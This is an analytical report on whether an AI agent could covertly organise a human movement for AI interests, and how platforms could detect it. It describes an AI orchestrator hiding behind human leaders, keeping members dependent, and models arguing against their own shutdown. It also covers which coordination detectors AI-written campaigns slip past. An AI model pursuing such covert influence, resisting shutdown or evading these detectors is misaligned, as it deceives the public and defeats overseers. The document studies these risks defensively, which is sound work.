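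Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, because the park has poor phone reception, and used her earphones as a microphone. She read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes on what should happen next. She noticed that one choice led to a part that made no sense, and the agents corrected the slides while people waited. Afterwards, the agents tried to order her a pizza without a credit card and failed.

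Accounts of attendance differ slightly. AI Digest gives 23 in its recap and about 25 in its log, while Schiavo gives "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. Only the recap's figure is exact, and the higher ones may include Schiavo and the person who streamed the event.

Most attendees either knew Schiavo, as her fiancé and one of her bosses did, or were interested in AI safety. She had volunteered only the day before, so some of them may have been coming anyway. Either way, the agents drew on people who already had ties to one another and an interest in AI. One person said they had flown in from Texas, which suggests novelty was a large part of the appeal.

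The event was not a campaign for AI interests. Some visitors to the chat posted material about "AI consciousness liberation," but it is described in the log as a distraction that took hours away from the agents' work.

### Better organisers, smaller crowd

A year later, newer models planned an event in the same city far more competently. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), another log that an AI model summarised, the staff set the goal on 8 June 2026 and the event took place on 13 June. By the first afternoon the agents had a sign-up page, and one had caught an error in the venue's address before it reached the flyers. Claude Fable 5 joined on the second day, tested the plans by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found that the guest would get stuck at one of the activities. The agents fixed the problem the same day.

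Fable 5 then missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model in response to a US export control directive. The staff told the other agents that day. Human organisers also miss events when they fall ill, but a movement that relied on one model could lose all its organisers at once.

This time the agents had help finding a venue. AI Digest assigned Schiavo to assist them. She offered two venues and signed the rental agreement for the one they chose. She also did the shopping, went to a print shop when her printer broke, and ran the evening.

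Only 15 people came, although more than 70 had said they would. More people came in 2025, even though the agents were much worse at planning then. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this time people had only five days' notice and an event organised by AI was no longer a first.

The agents also struggled during the event. One took 69 seconds to respond to its cue because it was reorganising its memory, and another missed cues entirely. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent identified it as a utility knife, another as a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle. These errors were harmless at a party, but an organiser that can't tell what is happening in the room would be little use if someone fainted or a fight broke out.

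Claims that an agent organised something alone deserve some suspicion. OpenClaw Manchester (2026) advertised a technology meetup on 1 April as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell," an AI agent. But Semafor reported that three people oversaw a team of seven agents. Gaskell also offered the same "exclusive" story to more than one reporter.

### Agents as employers

An AI orchestrator without volunteers could try to hire people. Agents can already do much of what a hiring manager does. Fortune (2026) describes a café that the company Andon Labs set up for an AI agent to run. When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers.

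At Andon Labs' San Francisco store, an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but the company formally employs them and guarantees their pay. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna started with $100,000 and a three-year lease, made mistakes with staff schedules, and placed large, unnecessary orders.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire strangers for single tasks. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but far fewer people have done any work through the site. Customers pay into an account that releases the money once they approve proof of the work.

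The most detailed study, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), collected all 303 tasks publicly listed on the site on 20 February. About a third were posted through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. The median pay was $25 per worker. The site marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of these showed no worker. The study's figures don't all agree, but workers seem to have filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. Applicants had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was a person, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human".

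The German newspaper Die Zeit reached an even bleaker conclusion using data that the site had left unprotected, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). Every profile showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and uses the story to promote them, but the finding is consistent with the 35 "completed" tasks that nobody seems to have done.

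Die Zeit also traced three people who had said they were hired by Memeothy, a bot credited with founding a religion on Moltbook. All three admitted that they had approached the bot themselves, and they had dealt with it through messages on X, not through RentAHuman. The bot's slow replies suggested that a person was involved. This was therefore not a clear case of a bot recruiting paid followers for an AI religion.

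Some later jobs did take place. In a March article for Futurism, Wilkins found that holding a sign in public had become the site's typical job. Wilkins followed an agent that offered a man in Mexico $270 to return a lobster to the sea. The man filmed himself doing it but said he hadn't been paid, while the agent's human handlers said they had sent the money. The agent couldn't watch the video, so the handlers had to describe it.

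Workers may dislike having an agent as a boss. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days that a WIRED reporter spent looking for work on the site. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

There is little sign of political use so far. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious tasks they found into six classes, none of them political, although five tasks paid people to follow or comment on social media accounts. The task closest to AI interests, posted from an agent's account, offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell. It included the line "I need a body" and got 31 applications.

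### What a paid crowd costs

Companies that supply crowds charge far more than RentAHuman's median. Crowds on Demand, an American firm, sends people to rallies and publicity stunts. Its founder claims that requests for paid protesters rose 400% in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is 'Crowds on Demand'?*. SideHusl's *Getting paid to protest* says that most of Crowds on Demand's live events pay each participant $150 to $500, depending on the length of the day.

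Suppose an AI orchestrator wants 25 people to demonstrate once a month for a year. At those rates, paying them would cost $3,750 to $12,500 each time, or $45,000 to $150,000 over the year, plus the firm's own charges. Volunteers would need only supplies. For a picnic after the 2025 event, Schiavo offered $100 for supplies and Eleos offered $250. At $350 a month, supplies would cost $4,200 a year, so the paid crowd would cost roughly 11 to 36 times as much.

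Students may be cheaper. *College Kids Paid To Protest OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Stoll, 2026) describes flyers at the University of North Carolina that offered $30 and a ready-made sign. At that price, 25 people would cost $9,000 a year, which is about twice as much as the volunteers, but an orchestrator with modest funds could afford it.

This sum leaves out the effort of finding volunteers. In the Dutch missile study, about one sympathiser in 18 marched. At that rate, an organiser would need around 450 sympathisers within travelling distance to get 25 volunteers. San Francisco may have that many people who sympathise with AI systems, but most towns probably don't.

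Organizers can pay people to attend a rally that has no cause. Fang describes two artists who hired Crowds on Demand to stage a rally about nothing in Arizona, where participants waved signs and silently pretended to shout. People who will protest about nothing for a fee have no reason to come back once the fee stops.

Payment can still introduce people to a cause they later take up, as it did for some of the Hong Kong students who returned to march unpaid. But those students had gone with classmates. An agent that hired 25 strangers through separate listings would be paying them to attend, which matters less than attending with people they know.

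Even a rumour of payment can damage sincere supporters. The North Carolina flyers disappeared after a day or two, nobody answered the phone number on them, and none of the protesters Stoll quotes says that anyone paid them. Hundreds of people protested there against several targets, yet the headline was about paid students. Such advertisements are also weak evidence about who was in a crowd. PolitiFact examined a false claim that everyone at a 2024 Kamala Harris rally was a paid actor. The people promoting the claim had illustrated it with a Craigslist advertisement.

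### Does online organising fill the streets?

The best evidence that social media can bring people together in person comes from Russia. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied whether cities with more users of VK, the country's largest social network, had more protests after the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011.

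Cities full of young, educated people might have both more VK users and more protesters, so a simple comparison of cities would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the way VK first spread. Its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied at St Petersburg State University, and its first users were students there. Cities that had sent more students to the university while Durov was there got VK earlier and ended up with more users. The researchers adjusted for the number of students each city had sent a few years before or after, so the remaining differences probably had little to do with local politics.

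A 10% increase in the number of VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest there by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

The researchers concluded that VK did this by making it easier for people to coordinate. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which fits this explanation, and the effect appeared only in cities above a certain size. VK doesn't seem to have turned people against the government. If anything, support for the government was higher where more people used the network.

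This partly favors an AI orchestrator, because agents are good at coordination. But VK connected people who lived in the same city and often knew each other, at a time when many of them were already angry about the election. A campaign for AI interests would have to reach people scattered across many cities and several platforms, most of whom have no such grievance. The Internet Research Agency's rallies in Houston are a closer comparison, and local activists brought out most of the crowd there.

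The study also can't show what happens when an outsider does the coordinating. Russians used VK to organise themselves, and they could see which of their friends were going. An agent can pass that information on, but only if people already have friends who are going.

### What someone has to do on the ground

Even a small gathering involves jobs that differ a good deal in how easily an agent could do them or hire someone for them.

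| Task | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programme, invitations and reminders | An agent | The 2026 agents did most of this in a few days |
| Shopping, printing and carrying signs | Hired people | Almost anyone can do these, and a photograph can confirm them |
| Venue contract, permit and insurance | A person or company willing to sign | Someone has to be legally responsible |
| Safety | Hired professionals at an ordinary meeting, trusted people at a tense protest | Participants have to follow their instructions under pressure |
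| Introductions to local groups | A trusted local person | Groups want to hear from someone they know |
| Decisions when plans fail | A trusted person who is present | An agent may not understand what is happening |

Liability is probably the hardest of these to get around. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so contract and labour law cannot treat it as an employer. If a participant got hurt at a march an agent had called, lawyers would look for whoever owned the agent or had signed the permit. Schiavo could sign for the venue in 2026 knowing that a real organisation was behind the event, but a supporter of AI interests who signed for an agent nobody admitted to owning would be taking the risk alone.

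Small events can skip some of this, as the 2025 agents did when the staff told them not to get a permit. Their event was 23 people listening to a story, which was unlikely to bother anyone. But a march that blocks traffic needs people who can talk to the police.

An orchestrator with money could hire an events company to handle most of the practical work, as human campaigns do. Hiring people whom the participants trust would be harder. Agency stewards can direct a crowd, but a nervous first-time marcher is more likely to stay if a friend stays too.

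Whoever is present also gets to make decisions. When Schiavo offered to shop for the picnic from the agents' list, she expected to use her own judgement. If they asked for whale milk and no napkins, she would leave out the milk and bring napkins anyway. Such changes hardly matter at a picnic, but at a demonstration the person on the spot decides whether to move the crowd when the police ask, and the agent that called the demonstration may not find out until afterwards.

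## Who would lead the movement and hold it together?

Anyone who decides when a crowd should act is leading it, and movements need many leaders. Ganz (2010) reports in *Leading Change* that the Grange, a nineteenth-century organisation of American farmers, had 450,000 members and 77,775 volunteer leadership posts, or about one for every six members. Only 17 of those posts were national. The Sierra Club, a modern environmental group, has one for every 60 members. At that ratio, a group made up of everyone who signed the main #Keep4o petition would need about 400 leaders, more than ten times the number of people who came to the campaign's vigil.

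An AI agent could write to all of those signers by itself. Whether an AI-led movement would still need more than a few human leaders depends on what leaders are for.

### Stories, plans and promises

Marshall Ganz worked for Cesar Chavez's farm workers' movement before he became a scholar of organising. He describes leadership as taking responsibility for creating conditions that let other people achieve a shared purpose despite uncertainty. Leaders build relationships, tell the movement's story, devise its strategy and get people to act.

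The story has three parts: why the speaker chose to act, what values the group shares, and what choice it faces now. The first part draws on moments of difficulty and decision in the speaker's life, and Ganz thinks it lacks authenticity if it leaves out the pain. A language model can write such a story in seconds, but most of it would be borrowed or invented. That may matter less than it seems, because an AI agent could coach thousands of people to tell true stories of their own. Barack Obama's first presidential campaign trained its volunteers to do this, though they often expected to have to learn his biography instead.

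Ganz thinks good strategy usually comes from a varied team. His example is a meeting in February 1966, when California grape workers had been on strike for five months. Someone proposed a protest camp outside the New York headquarters of Schenley, a liquor company that grew grapes. Others changed the idea to a bus tour and then a march, and Chavez suggested marching to Sacramento because the governor wanted to be re-elected. Lent was coming, so Chavez asked whether the march could be a pilgrimage that arrived on Easter Sunday. Schenley signed a union contract three days before the marchers were due.

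A current AI model could plausibly have made all those suggestions. It would have had more trouble predicting which ones would get farm workers to walk 300 miles. Chavez also wanted the walk to prepare the strikers for a long struggle, which it could do only because they walked it themselves.

Ganz says the skill people find hardest is asking for a definite commitment, such as a promise to be at a meeting at seven. Organisers dread a refusal, so they accept "I'll try", which spares everyone embarrassment. An AI agent could ask ten thousand people for a commitment and remind each of them. But embarrassment also makes people keep their promises, and most would probably find it easier to let down a chatbot than a neighbour.

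### The cost of too much help

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilising gets willing people to act, while organising develops people's motivation and skills so that they can take on more and eventually lead others.

AI agents look like excellent mobilisers, but they may have little reason to organise. In Scholars Strategy Network's *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015), a set of essays on Han's book, the campaigner Joy Cushman describes leaders who took up organising when they had more work than they could do alone or a sudden influx of volunteers to absorb. Either way, they had to decide whether to trust other people with real responsibility. An AI agent that can answer everyone at once might never face that decision.

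An AI agent could still choose to delegate, and it might be a patient coach. Han thinks people can do real organising online, so distance alone wouldn't prevent an agent from doing it. Her evidence comes mostly from white, middle-class members of a doctors' organisation and a climate campaign group, and she leaves open how well her findings apply elsewhere.

A movement that grows before its members have learned to work together can struggle to make decisions, as the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul did. Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* describes how a small protest there became a national movement within days, largely through social media. When the government invited the protesters to negotiate, they had no accepted way to choose representatives, so the government chose for them. It first chose television actors, whom the protesters rejected with derision. A second group, which included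 activists, came back with an offer of a national vote on the park's future. Protesters discussed the offer for about nine hours, in groups of hundreds, but had no procedure for making a binding decision. Police cleared the park while people were still unsure what to do.

Tufekci calls this inability to change course a "tactical freeze". An AI orchestrator could ease part of the problem by collecting thousands of opinions within an hour and drafting a compromise. But protesters would still need a reason to accept it, and many in Gezi Park refused to delegate decisions to anyone.

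Earlier movements had built some of that mutual trust through tedious work. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent about six months arranging buses, toilets, first-aid stations and sandwiches without mayonnaise, which might have spoiled in the August heat. They argued constantly and had to settle their differences. Tufekci calls the abilities people gain this way "network internalities". She compares a movement that skips this work to a climber who lets a Sherpa carry the gear. The climber reaches the same place as the Sherpa but may lack the strength for whatever comes next.

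If an AI orchestrator did all the work, the movement's members would miss the practice of doing it themselves. The more capable the orchestrator was, the less practice they would get, and the worse they would probably cope without it.

### Why people obey a leader

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three kinds of authority, based on legal rules, tradition, and charisma, by which he meant devotion to one person's exceptional qualities. An AI leader would have no tradition behind it and, at first, no formal office, so its authority would have to be charismatic. Followers might be devoted to it because they thought it unusually wise or felt that people had wronged it.

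Charisma depends on a personal relationship, so it can't directly survive the loss of the leader. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* explains Weber's term for the remedy, in which followers have to turn devotion to a person into an orderly way of deciding who holds power next. Although an AI leader doesn't age, developers replace models every few years, so a movement led by an AI would face this problem more often than one led by a human.

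Followers also notice what a leader risks. Cushman recalls that Ganz worked out his reading of the Book of Exodus in a jail cell while he was with the farm workers. Nobody can jail an AI, so if it called a march that ended in arrests, it would not share the marchers' danger. Its developer might delete it, which some supporters would regard as martyrdom, but the movement's members would not face that risk with it.

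An AI leader would also be difficult to hold accountable. Members can expel a human treasurer who steals from them, and a court can order repayment. They could vote to remove an AI, but the vote would have no effect unless they also controlled the accounts and computers it ran on.

### Three AI figureheads

People have already put AI systems at the head of political or quasi-political projects, but in each case a person kept control of the important parts.

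In the British general election of July 2024, voters in Brighton Pavilion could choose "AI Steve". The legal candidate was Steve Endacott, a businessman, who would have taken the seat himself. Voters could talk to the AI about policy at any hour, and Endacott promised to vote as the public told him through it. AI Steve came last, with 179 votes.

The Japanese party Path to Rebirth announced in September 2025 that an AI would be its leader. The party had won no seats in two elections that summer, and its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had stepped down. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researched AI, became the nominal head and said his job was to assist the AI. The AI was to help with tasks such as dividing resources among members, without dictating their political activities. This role was closer to an administrator's than a leader's, and a party in that condition would have been hard for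 anyone to lead.

Truth Terminal had a far bigger following and comes closest to a campaign for AI interests. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand researcher and artist, built it from a language model and gave it an account on X in 2024. There it joked, preached an obscene internet religion and talked about wanting independence. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency token based on its religion. Truth Terminal promoted the token, and its market value passed $1 billion within weeks, though it later lost most of that value.

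Ayrey reviewed the agent's posts, managed its money, and planned a nonprofit to hold its assets. The token's buyers are also hard to count as supporters, because owners gained from praising the agent. Truth Terminal shows that an AI character can attract attention and a lot of money, but being an AI wasn't enough to win votes for AI Steve. Neither had to keep a group of volunteers together when they disagreed.

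### Who could take the movement over?

Control would work differently depending on whether people knew about the AI and whether it led them or advised them.

If an AI leads openly, whoever controls the AI can take over the movement, whether that is its developer, the person who pays for it, or a hacker. In October 2024 someone broke into Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote another token. Followers might not notice a subtler change, since new instructions could change the leader's aims without changing its style. The movement might then serve the operator's interests while still presenting itself as a campaign for AI interests.

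Human leaders with AI advisers would be harder to capture in this way, because they could compare the advice with their own judgement and with one another's. A rival faction or a large donor could still take over, as in any movement. A less obvious risk is that if every local leader consults the same model, a small slant in its advice could push them all in one direction, and each would take the others' agreement as confirmation. Whether such a movement served AI interests would depend on what its human leaders believed. Most would probably care more about the AI systems they used than about other systems.

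The last possibility is that the human leaders don't know an AI orchestrator is behind them. This resembles the CIA's secret funding of American students, except that a few student leaders knew about the money. Leaders who thought the movement was theirs could take it wherever they liked. The orchestrator couldn't openly object, and each attempt to steer them back would give someone a reason to ask who was behind it.

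Suppose a developer negotiating with the leaders offers to store a retired model's weights permanently but never run them. The leaders might reasonably declare victory, even though an AI orchestrator trying to get computing power would have gained nothing.

Under any of the arrangements, a movement that can survive without its orchestrator needs leaders who can make their own decisions. Those leaders may settle for something the orchestrator didn't want, or decide that the orchestrator is a danger. An AI that simply wanted AI systems treated better might accept this, as many human founders have had to. An AI with a narrower goal of its own would have a reason to keep the members dependent on it, which would weaken the movement.

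### Staying together for years

Weber's charismatic movements lived on gifts and plunder. The introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* explains that gifts are an unstable source of income, so a lasting movement has to replace them with regular obligations, such as church taxes. Ganz adds that a movement is accountable to whoever provides its resources, whether outside donors or its own members. An AI orchestrator that paid for everything would be a large outside donor, and supporters would have no habit of paying dues if its money ran out.

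Changes of model could be more disruptive. If each model lasted about 21 months, as GPT-4o did in ChatGPT, a ten-year movement would need at least five handovers. If each handover had a 90% chance of preserving the original aims and the memory of who the members were, all five would succeed 59% of the time (0.9^5). The 90% is invented, but the AI Village's imaginary contact list and the drifting agents on Moltbook suggest that these failures can happen.

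An orchestrator could avoid forced retirement by running on a model that anyone can download, but it would still need accounts on platforms that could ban it. Members could recover from a ban if they had one another's phone numbers, but those who knew only the AI might have no way to find each other.

Relying on one model adds another weakness. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca points out that when many AI entities run on the same model, one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. Zucca is concerned with who would pay for the damage. In a movement, such a defect could make every branch's organiser give the same bad advice on the same day, whereas four hundred human organisers would rarely all make mistakes at once.

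Supporters of AI interests could also split over whether to save particular models, seek legal rights or avoid building more systems that might suffer. Unlike a human founder, an AI founder could end up on both sides of a split, because each faction could run its own copy with its own instructions and call the other faction's copy a fake.

### Laws against AI personhood

Four US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in 2026.

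Idaho's two-sentence law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not affect existing corporations. Tennessee's law is more detailed. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that it excludes AI systems from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and that it passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2.

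More states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 to 2. Its sponsor, Republican Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The idea has backers in both parties. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill planned by Democrat Adrielle Camuel that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

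Under these laws, people can still campaign for AI interests or set up a nonprofit to do it, as UFAIR's founder did, but an AI can't own the nonprofit's money itself. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that they would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office, so an AI leader couldn't be a director of its own organisation. The people who signed on its behalf could legally dismiss it.

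A ban can also give a movement something to fight, as the removal of GPT-4o did, but so far this has hardly happened with the state bills. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* surveyed such bills in twelve states and found near-identical wording and signs of coordination among supporters, but virtually no organised opposition. The paper argues that the bans are premature because legislators can't settle by statute whether a machine could be conscious. It expresses uncertainty about whether AI personhood would be wise and mainly argues for leaving the question open, which is a reasonable position but one that would bring few people out to protest.

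Political opportunity theory suggests that votes of 93 to 2 will discourage recruits, because they would see little chance of winning. Delaware might offer an easier route. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that the state is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely. Such an agent could control property in practice, whatever its legal status, so an AI-led movement would depend less on human trustees.

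Hoel and Aguirre want to prevent this. They argue that almost any right granted to AI systems would start a slide towards disempowering people, and they propose that a natural person should always control an AI system. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a well-established nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A movement for AI interests would therefore face organised opponents from the start, some of whom take AI's abilities very seriously.

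### A dispute among AI leaders

The heads of AI companies seem unlikely to be allies. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to *Newsweek*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

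If Axios is right, some people inside a leading developer may be open to giving AI systems much more power. That alone wouldn't make them supporters of AI interests, since they might want AI to make decisions only because it would make better ones for people. Other people could want companies to preserve old models without wanting those models to have any say in government. Opponents may ignore this difference and accuse people who want retired models preserved of wanting AI to rule them.

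## What early signs could platforms watch for?

Platforms can learn more from how a movement is organised than from its posts, because a post in favour of AI rights looks much the same whether a sincere supporter or an AI orchestrator wrote it. An AI orchestrator without real supporters has to invent some, and it has to find or pay people to attend marches. Social networks, AI developers and payment services each see a different part of this work.

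| Who can see it | Sign | Obstacle behind it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social networks | Accounts post the same thing, or share the same obscure links, within minutes | Trust: one controller has to look like many people | Everyone is reacting to the same news or answering an open appeal |
| Social networks | Most of a group's accounts date from the same few weeks | The organiser has no existing membership to draw on | One event, such as the removal of a chatbot, brought in newcomers |
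| AI developers | One workspace writes for many personas | Trust: the organiser lacks real people to speak for the cause | A marketing agency or a novelist is at work |
| AI developers | A model argues for its own interests, unasked, with many unrelated users | The campaign needs its first sincere supporters | Training has left the model with an odd habit |
| Payment, gig and event services | One payer stands behind many local organisers who seem independent | An AI agent can't turn up in person or lead on the spot | A national charity is covering its branches' costs |

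Honest campaigns also produce all of these signs, so platforms need to know how much more often orchestrated campaigns produce them. The best measurements are of the signs that social networks can see.

### How software finds coordinated accounts

Coordination detection compares accounts with one another instead of judging each one separately. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this method assumes independent people usually differ at least a little in what they do online. The software records each account's actions, such as sharing a particular link, and connects accounts that took the same ones. It can give less weight to actions that are common across the platform, because two accounts that keep sharing the same obscure blog posts warrant more scrutiny than two that share the day's main news story.

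Match counts also need to be corrected for how much each account posts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) divides the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two accounts' total posts. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 40 matches would score 40 ÷ √(400 × 400) = 0.1, while two small accounts with 20 posts each and 10 matches would score 10 ÷ √(20 × 20) = 0.5. Without the correction, the news channels' 40 matches would look more suspicious than the small accounts' 10, even if the channels were just covering the same events.

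The last step is to look for groups of accounts with unusually strong connections to one another. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that studies typically do this with modularity optimisation, which divides the network so that more of its connections fall inside groups than chance would predict. But Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that such methods find groups in any network, including a random one. A cluster of similar accounts is therefore worth investigating, but doesn't by itself show that the accounts are coordinated.

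### Traces that human campaigns left

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) showed how well coordinated activity revealed 33 large astroturfing campaigns from before the current AI systems. Twitter had exposed nearly all of these campaigns. The researchers connected two accounts if they posted the same message, or repeatedly retweeted the same messages, within a minute of each other.

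On average, this rule caught 74% of the accounts in a campaign. For the Internet Research Agency's American accounts, it caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users who were similarly active. The agency's fake Black Lives Matter activists and fake Trump supporters belonged to one connected network, although they addressed opposite audiences.

Schoch and colleagues also checked an apparently genuine grassroots campaign in Germany, in which people posted personal messages to encourage vaccination. Its participants matched one another about as rarely as random users did. A sincere campaign for AI interests might pass the same test, even if its members had openly agreed on a hashtag.

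There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, Twitter may have found the campaigns by similar methods, which would make the rule look better than it is. The researchers partly addressed this by including a South Korean campaign whose account names came from secret service agents' laptops. Second, the researchers think the traces exist because hired staff save themselves work, for example by reusing a message across several accounts, and because many of them keep office hours. An AI agent has no boss to deceive and doesn't keep office hours, so it may not leave the same traces.

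Recent investigations have still found signs of coordination. On 11 September 2025, websites posing as independent newsrooms published almost identical articles about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic traced about 70 such sites to one account and a French advertising agency. More than 250 accounts on X promoted the sites, and most of these accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the agency was also setting up the sites. The sites also shared hosting and credited their articles to journalists who didn't exist, which distinguishes them from real newspapers that run the same news agency story at the same time.

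OpenAI linked two sets of fake accounts by combining several weak cues. One set criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT data had leaked. Accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Any one of these facts could easily be true of a new user who joined X to complain about a chatbot.

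The software that people post with can be another clue. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examined 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. One family of 48 similarly named apps had served 12 unrelated campaigns, probably as a rented service. Adding app use to a detector gave a "modest but consistent" improvement. The gain may have been modest partly because honest groups share scheduling tools too. X has stopped showing researchers which app a post came from, so outsiders can no longer use this clue.

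### Tests on campaigns that language models wrote

In October 2026, Antonakaki and Ioannidis published a test of whether detectors could find campaigns written by a language model. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, and added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels that spread fictional rumours. This let them know which channels belonged to the campaigns, which researchers rarely know for certain on a real platform.

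Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns with that trait. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, even when some were in English and others in Russian. When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels for campaigns that posted their message often. For the hardest campaign, which posted its message less often, it wrongly flagged 16.6%, and the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would probably have included none from the campaign.

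The detector made more mistakes with some communities than with others. In the hardest case, it wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are rough. Error rates were highest in communities whose channels tended to repeat the same sources.

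Supporters of AI interests may be another such community. Many people with spiral personas let a chatbot write almost everything they posted, so their posts would resemble one another even if nobody coordinated them. In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model also wrote the posts in ordinary channels. Those channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity than real ones, and every detector failed to distinguish the campaign from the ordinary channels.

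In the simulation, some ordinary channels saw a campaign's story and repeated it in their own posts, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign. In a real movement, people who post like this could be the sincere supporters whose existence is in question.

Language models can identify some bots, but not reliably. La Gatta and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested one on three datasets of accounts dating from 2011 to 2020. The model found between 46% and 62% of the bots, and between 58% and 74% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Because the datasets are old, these results are weak evidence about accounts that current AI agents run.

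*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) advises platforms to make sure their detectors work well on behaviour alone, because detectors that rely on content will gradually get worse as language-model accounts spread. Behaviour may still be informative, since *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can produce coordination patterns similar to those of real campaigns without a person directing them. But it points out that memes, viral trends and shared identities also make people act alike, and a movement is supposed to have a shared identity.

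### What AI developers can see

An AI developer can notice a campaign before it has an audience, because it sees the requests for text. In Kenya, someone used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic also found that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group were using a shared AI agent. Every workspace followed the same playbook, although the users showed no visible signs of coordinating.

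The number of personas is weak evidence of deception by itself, because a marketing agency might write openly for forty clients or a novelist might invent forty characters. An instruction to make posts look spontaneous is much stronger evidence, because an honest campaign seldom needs it.

Anthropic's own investigations uncovered the operations in Bangladesh and among the Iranian exiles, but outsiders alerted it to others. It found the Kenyan one after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. A tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner led it to another in the Central African Republic. A developer looking only at its own records could not have followed an organiser from one company's model to another's.

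Unprompted advocacy differs from other signs because it concerns the model more than its users. Suppose a chatbot brings up its own shutdown in 2 of every 100,000 conversations about recipes, tax forms and other unrelated subjects. If the rate rises to 40 in 100,000 after an update, the update has probably changed something the developer should understand. The developer would have to exclude conversations in which the user raised the subject first, since chatbots tend to follow their users. It could do most of this counting automatically, without employees reading private conversations.

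The spiral personas suggest that the sign could be useful. Lopez pieced the pattern together from Reddit months after it began, and a developer with access to the conversations could presumably have noticed it sooner.

A rise in such talk would not prove that the model had a plan. The experiment with GPT-4.1 showed that a small amount of training on a related subject can be enough to make a model object to being shut down. It would be more worrying if the model started sending unrelated users to the same petition or encouraging them to recruit their friends, because a movement needs connections between its members, which a chatbot with only a strange verbal habit has no need to create.

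### What payment and event services can see

To stage a street protest, an AI orchestrator needs people to book rooms, print signs and attend. If it pays for all of that, a payment company or booking site may notice that the same customer is paying for supposedly independent groups in a dozen cities.

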